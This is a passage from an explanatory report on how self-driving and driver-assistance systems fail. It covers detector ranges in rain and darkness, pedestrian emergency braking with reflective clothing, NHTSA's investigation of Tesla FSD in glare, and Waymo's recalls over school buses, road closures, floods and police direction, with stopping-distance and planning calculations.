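| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 10.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 27.4 | 34.5 | 24.2 |

The averages include both strict and lenient thresholds, so a detector that averages 30 metres may still find some cars farther away. Comparisons within the table are safer. Deformable DETR was the best detector for cars on a clear day but the worst on a rainy night, so its fair-weather results would have been a poor guide for a developer choosing a detector. Grounding DINO's detection distance for the car fell by 7% in rain alone and by 68% on a rainy night. The test included no drives on dry nights, so it cannot separate the effect of darkness from the combined effect of darkness and rain.

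Streetlights increased the detection distance for the car with four of the five detectors but reduced it for the dummy with all five. Reflections from the wet road may be part of the reason, but it is hard to tell from one dummy on one track. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho, which made it more visible in pilot tests, so its detection distances may be longer than they would have been without it.

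Standard accuracy measures can hide these differences. On the rainy night, DyHead beat GLIP on a standard score that combines missed detections with false alarms (0.53 against 0.45), but GLIP's average distance was 16 metres longer. The standard score pools boxes from all distances, so it doesn't measure how far ahead a car can rely on them. The new measure broadly agreed with the old ones in 11 of the study's 16 experiments.

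Two detectors in the table, GLIP and Grounding DINO, were pretrained on images paired with text. GLIP kept 62% of its distance for the car on the rainy night, more than any other detector. Grounding DINO kept 32%, about the same as YOLOX, which had no such pretraining. For the dummy, the two pretrained with text kept the largest shares, 88% and 63%. This pretraining seems to help, but the detectors also differ in other ways, and none was trained on this track. On the rainy night, every detector's distance for the car was well short of the shortest clear-day distance.

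Carmakers are relying on the same approach. Tesla credits a vision network trained on millions of internet videos with a 25-fold improvement in its rate of critical interventions, according to release notes reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The notes don't include the mileage or conditions behind that figure, so it can't be compared with the measurements here.

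### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Bad weather makes pedestrians harder for both people and machines to recognise. Reflective clothing can also make pedestrians harder to recognise, even though people wear it to be easier to see.

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes a test of automatic emergency braking by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The institute had already found that such systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made almost no difference on dark roads. In the new test, it drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a moving person. The table shows how much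 the two cars that performed worse slowed on average, using low beams, at three levels of crosswalk lighting. Federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
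| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru Forester stopped in every run except one, in which the dummy wore the strips and the car slowed by 82%. Its results show that a production car could pass the test. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%, and neither slowed at all when the dummy wore the strips, whatever the lighting.

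In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) suggest that the software may have treated the bright strips as separate pieces instead of one human form, but they did not establish the cause. All three cars had cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two cars that performed poorly had radar.

Kidd and Spivey made only 167 runs in total. They tested each combination of clothing, lighting and crossing direction at most three times, and stopped early if a car repeatedly failed to respond. They saw no evidence that extra lighting made braking worse, which is odd given that the Honda's results for white clothing fell from 95% to 62% when the light doubled, but with so few runs the fall could be chance. The zeros for the strips are harder to explain by chance because they recur for two cars at every level of light. It is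 still unknown whether the strips would cause the same trouble on the fluorescent clothing that road workers wear.

The Honda had earned the second-highest rating in the institute's ordinary night-time test, in which the dummies always wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that a standard dummy may encourage manufacturers to build software that recognises the dummy better than it recognises other pedestrians, and they suggest varying the clothes.

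In night-time tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, the share of collisions avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% with newer cars in 2025, AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports. But the effect of high-visibility clothing remained unpredictable, ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Tesla and the warning that comes too late

If a car's software cannot recognise what is ahead, it should at least detect the problem in time to slow down or warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), does this. FSD steers and brakes by itself under a human driver's supervision, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added degradation detection, software meant to detect when the cameras are not working well.

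NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. When it closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In its answers to NHTSA, Tesla disclosed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

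Tesla began working on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare. Working from raw pixel counts could avoid losses in later image processing, but it cannot remove the random variation that stray light adds or recover detail lost when a pixel fills up.

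The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA examines a suspected defect in depth and after which it can seek a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is reviewing six more incidents. Nine crashes among so many vehicles provide little evidence of how often the system fails. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes also provide no comparison with how human drivers would have fared in the same glare.

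NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, requires Tesla to provide some of the missing numbers, including the miles driven with FSD each month and the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The agency also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, though the title alone is only weak evidence of that.

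The letter mainly covers conditions that a car cannot clear for itself, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. The Virginia results for rainy nights suggest that this focus could leave out a large part of the problem.

On 6 August NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on photon-counting, the radar document and the individual crashes, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

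### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is more general than degradation detection. It is meant to flag any input unlike the training data, whether the cause is dust, a deer or a new kind of road sign.

Some monitors use the classifier's raw scores $z_k$, because the shares that the softmax makes from them hide how strong the evidence is. Such a monitor calculates

$$S = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

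which is 3.2 for the deer's raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 but −6.8 for −7, −9 and −10, the set that gave the same shares. A low $S$ means that the evidence is weak for every category, and the monitor raises an alarm when $S$ falls below a threshold. Other monitors compare the network's internal features for a new image with those of the training images and raise an alarm if the nearest ones are far away. Either kind can fail when the network computes much the same features for a strange object as for a familiar one. Training taught the network to tell its own categories apart, and nothing in that required it to keep a deer separate from all of them.

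False alarms are the harder problem. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of familiar frames raises 360 false alarms an hour. To raise only one false alarm every 100 hours, it could flag only one familiar frame in 3.6 million.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the monitor's strangeness scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar frames and on 3 for unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 75% of unfamiliar frames. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 3 in 10 million requires a threshold of about 5, which catches only 2% of unfamiliar frames.

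With the looser threshold, most alarms are false. Xu and colleagues judged 0.03% of miles to be rare and difficult. If the same share of frames is unfamiliar, an hour of driving contains about 11 unfamiliar frames. The monitor detects eight of them and raises 360 false alarms, so about one alarm in 46 is real.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If errors in successive frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would happen about once in 28 hours. But frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so an odd billboard that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. Counting each run of alarms as a single event helps more. If each run lasts two seconds, the 360 flagged frames amount to 18 interruptions an hour, which is still far too many for a car that brakes at each one.

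A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs is only a rough guide to risk. A car can safely drive past a parade float it has never encountered, and many dangerous situations involve something as ordinary as a pedestrian in the dark.

### Objects that someone has altered on purpose

Researchers have shown that a person can alter an object, such as a road sign, so that software misclassifies or misses it while people still recognise it easily. This is also a distribution shift, but one chosen by an adversary. A long enough record of driving gives some idea of how often weather causes errors, because weather varies without regard to the detector's weaknesses. An adversary looks for those weaknesses, so past driving is a poor guide to how often anyone will exploit them. An attacker needs only one altered sign that works, so a detector can be vulnerable even if it fails on just one in a million possible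 altered signs and its average performance looks excellent.

Fooling a recognition system is harder with an altered physical object than with an altered digital image, because distance, angle and light keep changing as the car approaches. A second type of sensor can make it harder still, since paint that misleads a camera does not change the shape a lidar measures. The second sensor helps less with the meaning of a sign, which only the camera can read, though a stored map may show which sign should be there.

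## Seeing the objects but misreading the situation

A car can detect every bus, cone and police officer around it and still do the wrong thing. Waymo's safety recalls provide some of the clearest public evidence of this. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five such reports about how its cars behaved around school buses, floodwater, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic.

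The reports are short and contain only Waymo's account, but they are detailed enough to distinguish four faults. The software may fail to recognise a situation. It may also recognise the situation but give priority to something less important, respond too weakly, or lose the information a few seconds later. Each fault needs a different repair. For example, more training images of roadworks can help software that does not recognise roadworks, but not software that recognises them and gives priority to another hazard.

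### Closed ramps and lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars and describes two sets of events. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

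Elliot Slade was riding home from San Mateo in a Waymo that month when it drove through a construction zone. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he recalls construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up.

A closed lane is harder to recognise than a cone. A detector can draw a box around a cone, but it takes several cones, a sign and the lane markings to show that a lane is closed. Federal guidance allows up to 130 feet (40 metres) between cones beside a closed lane on a 65 mph road. Software that detects every cone but only tries not to hit any can find a gap more than eight cars long to drive through. The stored map also shows the lane as open unless someone has updated it.

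Engineers can often tell the two causes apart by replaying the car's records. If the software had marked the lane as closed before the car entered it, the fault lay in how it ranked the hazards; otherwise, recognition failed. Both can be to blame. For example, software that puts the chance of a closure at only 30% may steer into the lane to avoid a moderate hazard, when it would have stayed out had it been certain. Outsiders need the records too. In its investigation of the school-bus cases, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

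### When one driving rule overrides another

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. Waymo's cars are also designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. In autumn 2025 these two requirements conflicted. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out, because the software calculated that they might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.

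The cars already had features for priority vehicles, but they began to behave this way only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past its extended arm.

A simple model shows how a change in prediction can reverse a decision about priority. Many planners assign a cost to each unwanted outcome and choose the action with the lowest expected total. Suppose that passing an extended stop arm costs 10 and blocking a priority vehicle costs 15. (These numbers are invented.) If $q$ is the estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus, waiting costs $15q$ and driving on costs 10, so the car waits as long as

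$$15q < 10, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If the old prediction software estimates $q$ at 0.3, the cost of waiting is 4.5 and the car stays where it is. If the new software estimates $q$ at 0.8 for the same scene, the cost of waiting is 12 and the car drives off, although nobody has changed the underlying costs. The new predictions could even be more accurate on average, so a test of the prediction software alone might not reveal the problem.

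Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in how often cars passed school buses. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The corrected software no longer puts getting out of a priority vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

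The equivalent in the model would be a strict order of rules. The planner would compare its options on the more important rule first and use the lesser one only to break ties, so no value of $q$ could make the car pass the bus. This works well for school buses because waiting does little harm.

Ranking hazards in a strict order would be dangerous on a freeway. A car that always put staying out of closed lanes first would hit a lorry stopped ahead of it even when it could have swerved into an empty closed lane. The software has to weigh such hazards against each other, and it can get the weights wrong, as it may have done in the Bay Area. Waymo's remedy prioritises construction zones "more appropriately" over other freeway hazards, which suggests that it adjusts the weights rather than imposing a strict order.

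### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, in extreme weather, and that nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping for a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The recall covers 3,791 cars.

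In this case the software detected the hazard and responded in the right direction, but not strongly enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the water is too deep, $L$ the loss from driving into deep water, and $s$ the cost of stopping for water that turns out to be shallow. Stopping is the better choice when

$$pL > (1-p)\,s$$

If $L$ is a hundred times $s$, the car should stop whenever $p$ is above about 1%.

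Slowing down first makes sense if the car can learn more while it still has room to stop. This is difficult with floodwater, because cameras and lidar may detect the water's surface but not its depth. A map of road heights could help, since the water's edge shows how high the water has risen. If the road is 12.0 metres above sea level at the edge and dips to 11.5 metres further on, the water there is half a metre deep. Waymo did not explain in its filing why the car kept going.

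On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that uses weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The remedy does not change how the cars respond to water. It should work for roads known to flood in heavy rain, but it would not help if a burst water main flooded some other road on a dry day. In May, NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe a permanent remedy in an amended filing.

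### A police officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It stopped, as an officer had signalled, and crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* takes this sequence from Waymo's recall filing, number 26E087. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, reports that Waymo found its software did not fully retain an officer's command while the officer was hidden. The company linked no other collision to this fault.

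Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a crash report that Waymo submitted in May. It probably describes the same collision, although the published copy omits the exact day. The crash is listed as happening in Austin, Texas, at 8 mph, with damage to both cars and no reported injuries. The other driver was following an officer's direction. According to the report, the Waymo car stopped and went ahead "after cross traffic cleared". The report doesn't mention an order to stay put. If this is the same crash, a researcher with only this report would have had trouble classifying it as a failure to obey an officer.

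Tracking software has to decide how long to keep an object that it can no longer detect. If it deletes objects immediately, the planner stops accounting for a pedestrian who walks behind a van, but if it keeps them too long, the car brakes for objects that are no longer there. A common compromise is to project the object's last known motion forward, let the uncertainty grow, and delete the object after a set number of missed detections. If the object's speed is uncertain by half a metre per second, its position is uncertain by a metre after two seconds and by five metres after ten.

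The software should also treat a hidden officer differently from one who has left. Suppose it puts the probability that an officer is still at the intersection at 95%, and it detects an officer in plain view 90% of the time. If it has a clear view and detects nobody, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 1} \approx 0.66$$

If a lorry is blocking the view, the software will detect nobody whether or not the officer is there. The missing detection is therefore not evidence either way, so the probability should stay at 95%. Software that doesn't account for the lorry will lower the probability with every frame, even though the frames contain no new information about the officer.

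While an officer is hidden from view, the car's estimate of the officer's position becomes less certain every second, but an order to stop stands until the officer waves the car on or stops directing traffic. Software can store the order as a state that only those events can end. But if the officer leaves while hidden, the car may wait until someone in remote assistance intervenes. Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness, since it discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

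AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished on 6 November, so the cars went without the full correction for four to six months after the collision. According to AutoSpies, the recall notice was late partly because Waymo and NHTSA were discussing how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control.

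### Freeway closures after the first fixes

Waymo has changed its cars or their operating domain several times because of freeway closures. The table lists these changes up to the closed-lane recall (26E086) that Waymo filed for 4,488 cars on 19 November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What Waymo did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| After 19 April | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them | Seven cars entered lanes under construction on 18 May |
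| 19 May | Restricted freeway driving again | No reported entries before service resumed |
| 16 to 29 June | Installed software to recognise construction zones, give them more priority and slow down in them | Eight cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November |
| 6 November | Narrowed the operating domain to avoid closed lanes | Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |
| 10 and 11 November | Added further restrictions | Freeway rides stopped nationwide the following week |

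Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, according to the construction-zone filing, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives the date as July. The three cars of 9 November are probably the three that California's Department of Motor Vehicles says entered a construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says these cars entered on separate occasions, but Waymo's filing gives one date for all three.

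To get California's freeway ban of 11 November lifted, Waymo has to show the department that it has corrected the faults that led to the ban. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

Besides the construction zones, the department based the ban on an incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass a police car during a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, often to let crews clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it. Rivers places this a day after three cars drove into the construction zone, so it would have happened on 10 November and would not be one of the eleven closed-lane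 events.

### Whether a fix covers the next case

The traffic break is the clearest sign that Waymo's fixes were too narrow. According to the filing, the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the software detects that the car may be in a construction zone. A traffic break closes a freeway without any cones, signs or roadworks near the car. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police the first time he encountered one.

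But the June update also failed to prevent some cases much like those that had prompted it. Tiền Phong reports that the eight cars from October and early November failed to correctly identify lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, and that the three cars from 9 November entered a zone marked with cones. Cones had marked the closure in May too.

The update may still have made such cases rarer. Waymo expanded its freeway service in California in August, and more driving brings more encounters with closures. Without the number of freeway miles or closures before and after the update, nobody outside the company can calculate the change in the rate. The recall lists no closed-lane events for about 14 weeks, between late June and the end of September, and then eleven in under six weeks. The expansion may explain this pattern, or Waymo may have started counting these events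 only on 1 October. A later software release may also have introduced the fault, as happened with the school buses.

The number of cars involved can make the evidence behind a fix look stronger than it is. A statistical rule due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next case will be of a kind not met before:

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases so far and $n_1$ the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Waymo's first thirteen cases were six drives past ramp signs and seven between cones. Neither kind occurred only once, so the estimate is zero.

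The rule assumes that cases are independent, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so one closure can confuse several of them in a day. Counting each day as one case is therefore more realistic than counting each car. That gives two cases with ramp signs and one with cones, which raises the estimate to one in three. Three cases are too few for a reliable figure, and the estimate also depends on how one sorts them into kinds.

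Waymo says the eleven closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, and calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". It also argues that its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The cars' ability to detect and avoid people may be part of the reason there were no collisions in the closed lanes. But even if one in five such entries ended in a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in eleven entries. Workers in a closed lane may also turn their backs or step out from behind a lorry because they expect no traffic, so a car that avoids people well elsewhere could have more trouble there.

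### School buses after the remedy

The school-bus fix has been in use for a year, and violations have continued. On 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo finished installing it, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had fixed the problem and would file a recall. Her inquiry followed a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when pupils were getting on and off buses. Waymo decided on a recall eight days after Topka's inquiry.

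The district counted at least five violations after the fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some may have involved cars that did not have it yet, since the installation took from 5 to 17 November. But Waymo cars also illegally passed a stopped school bus in January 2026, when the installation was already complete. The NTSB is investigating that incident.

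The conflict with priority vehicles may not have been the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to it across all its cities, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin alone, though not every violation leads to a citation. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation, the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. That also looked different from a car stopping behind a bus and then moving off.

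In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy has worked, covering nearly 3,000 Waymo cars. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times, but the corrected software has also been in use for much longer. It has been in use for a year, while the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. If there had been 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the following twelve, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by three-quarters.

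Waymo says the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to check this claim. A lower violation rate would show that the update helped, but each violation since the update still needs an explanation, because Waymo designed it to keep its cars stopped.

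## Predicting movement and stopping in time

Software that interprets a situation correctly must still act early enough. How early depends on the car's speed, the delay before its brakes take hold, and how hard they can slow it. Other road users will move in the meantime, so the software also has to predict where they will be.

### How far a car travels before it stops

A car moving at speed $v$ keeps that speed during the delay $t$, while its sensors record an object, its software decides to brake and its brakes begin to grip. It covers a distance $vt$ in that time. If it then slows at a steady rate $a$, it needs $v/a$ seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is $v/2$, so it covers another $v^2/(2a)$. The total is

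$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A rate of 7 metres per second squared is a hard stop on a dry road, and a slippery road might allow only 4.

| Speed | Dry road, 0.5 s delay | Slippery road, 0.5 s delay | Dry road, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 15 m | 21 m | 20 m |
| 40 mph | 32 m | 49 m | 41 m |
| 65 mph | 75 m | 120 m | 89 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled before braking starts and quadruples the braking distance. Some systems take more than half a second to start braking. On the research car that He and Shi measured, the software alone took slightly longer than that on average.

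The car has to recognise a stationary object at least this far away. If the lidar makes ten sweeps a second and the software waits for two more sweeps to confirm a detection, a car travelling at 40 mph needs another 3.6 metres. If the object is an approaching car, that car needs room to stop too, so its stopping distance has to be added.

The formula also gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance $D$:

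$$v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aD} - at$$

On the Virginia test track, the best detector spotted the dummy pedestrian at an average of 24 metres on a rainy night. A car that starts braking after half a second on a slippery road can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 27 mph or less. This speed is a rough guide, because the average mixed strict and lenient standards of detection.

Recognising an object slightly too late can still mean a fast collision, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. The impact speed is

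$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - vt)}$$

At 40 mph on a dry road, a car that recognises an obstacle at 25 metres instead of 32 hits it at about 22 mph.

### Several futures for each road user

A cyclist approaching a junction may turn left or ride straight on. The average of those paths would lead towards the corner between the two roads, where neither path goes, so prediction software usually produces several possible paths for each road user and estimates the probability of each. It bases these predictions on the road user's label and recent movement, the map, and the positions of everyone nearby.

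The planner then generates candidate paths for the car itself and compares their expected costs, as in the school-bus model. A simple formula for the total is

$$J = \sum_k p_k\,C_k + R + Q$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of future $k$, $C_k$ the cost of any collision in that future, $R$ a penalty for breaking traffic rules, and $Q$ a penalty for discomfort and delay. Here is an invented example in which a car at 30 mph approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. None of the options breaks a rule, so $R$ is zero.

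| Option | Collision cost if she waits (94%) | If she walks out (5%) | If she runs out (1%) | Discomfort and delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to 30 mph | 0 | 40 | 1,000 | 0 | 12 |
| Ease off to 20 mph | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2 | 4 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The car slows gently. If the chance that the pedestrian runs out were 10%, and the chance that she waits 85%, braking hard would carry the lowest penalty. If the chances of her walking and running out were only 0.5% and 0.1%, the car would keep its speed. Slowing gently also gives the planner time to take account of what she does.

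Predicting each road user's movement separately can give badly wrong results. If two drivers approach a narrow gap between parked cars from opposite directions, each with a 50% chance of going first, software that treats them as independent calculates a 25% chance that both will drive in. But they can see each other, and one will almost certainly wait. People also react to the robotaxi. Drivers on a busy road often make room for a car that starts to merge, so a planner that assumes they won't may wait a long time for a gap.

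### Needless braking

How readily a car brakes depends on these probabilities and consequences, a trade-off similar to the one engineers face when they set a detection threshold. If a car passes 200 people on the pavement every hour and one in 100,000 steps out in front of it, it meets one real emergency every 500 hours on average. If the software wrongly predicts that 1% of the others will step out, and the car brakes hard for each, it makes about a thousand needless emergency stops for every necessary one.

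Needless stops can also cause collisions. If two cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers while its driver reacts. At 40 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 18 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 27 metres before it starts to brake, and it hits the car in front.

Making the software more tolerant reduces this risk, but then it may brake too late for a real person. Uber accepted the risk of late braking with the one-second delay in its Tempe car. Some tolerance is unavoidable, because a car programmed to avoid everything its sensors detected would stop for drifting leaves, exhaust steam and plastic bags. The software therefore needs some way to decide which objects matter.

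### A towed pickup, a utility pole and some chains

Three of Waymo's earlier recalls involved errors in prediction or in judging which objects to avoid. One followed two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, when a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo coming up behind in that lane clipped the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the pickup too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Both happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024.

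The filing does not describe the path that the software predicted, but the pickup's angle could have made the prediction wrong, because vehicles usually travel in the direction they point. If a vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second and the software assumes that it will follow a heading 20 degrees off its true course, the predicted position after two seconds is nearly seven metres too far to one side. That error could place the pickup in another lane when it was going to stay in its own.

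The pole was not moving at all. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface
- the perception software gave it a "low damage score"
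- it was in the car's intended path
- nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away

The filing does not define the damage score. Its name suggests that it estimates how much harm a collision would do. If so, the software had detected the pole but scored it like something a car can safely touch. Waymo updated both the software and the map on 672 cars. The map update addressed the first condition, so a low damage score alone would no longer cause a collision with a pole that Waymo had mapped correctly.

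Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a recall of 1,212 cars over collisions with gates and with chains hung across the road. NHTSA cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo disclosed nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo blames how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but doesn't say which applied in each case. Chains are hard to detect. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about ten centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a chain two centimetres thick can hang between them.

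Waymo says a software release of 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but the filing contains no collision rate from before or after it. The last of the sixteen collisions happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still installing the release, and it is unclear from the filing whether that car had it. Waymo's five recalls since December 2025 mostly involve how its cars interpret a scene. This is consistent with the cars having become better at avoiding plain obstacles, but recalls are too few and too varied to measure any improvement.

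### A following distance that needs no forecast

Because predictions can easily be wrong, some engineers want a minimum distance that does not depend on them. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) starts from the premise that no driver can be absolutely safe. A car surrounded by others cannot stop them from driving into it. A driver who allowed for the worst that everyone else might do could not drive at all, and overly defensive driving would confuse people and block traffic. The rules therefore aim to ensure that the car does not cause a collision, and they allow for bad behaviour by others only within stated limits.

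The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

As *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains, this worst-case calculation removes the need to estimate what the other driver intends. The terms are as follows:

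- $v_r\rho$ is the distance that the rear car covers at its current speed $v_r$ during its response time $\rho$.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2$ is the extra distance if it happens to be accelerating as hard as it can, at $a_{\text{acc}}$, during that time.
- The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached. It brakes at $b_{\min}$, the least braking it promises to apply.
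- The last term is the braking distance of the front car, which has speed $v_f$ and may brake as hard as $b_{\max}$. The formula subtracts it because the front car also moves forward while it stops.

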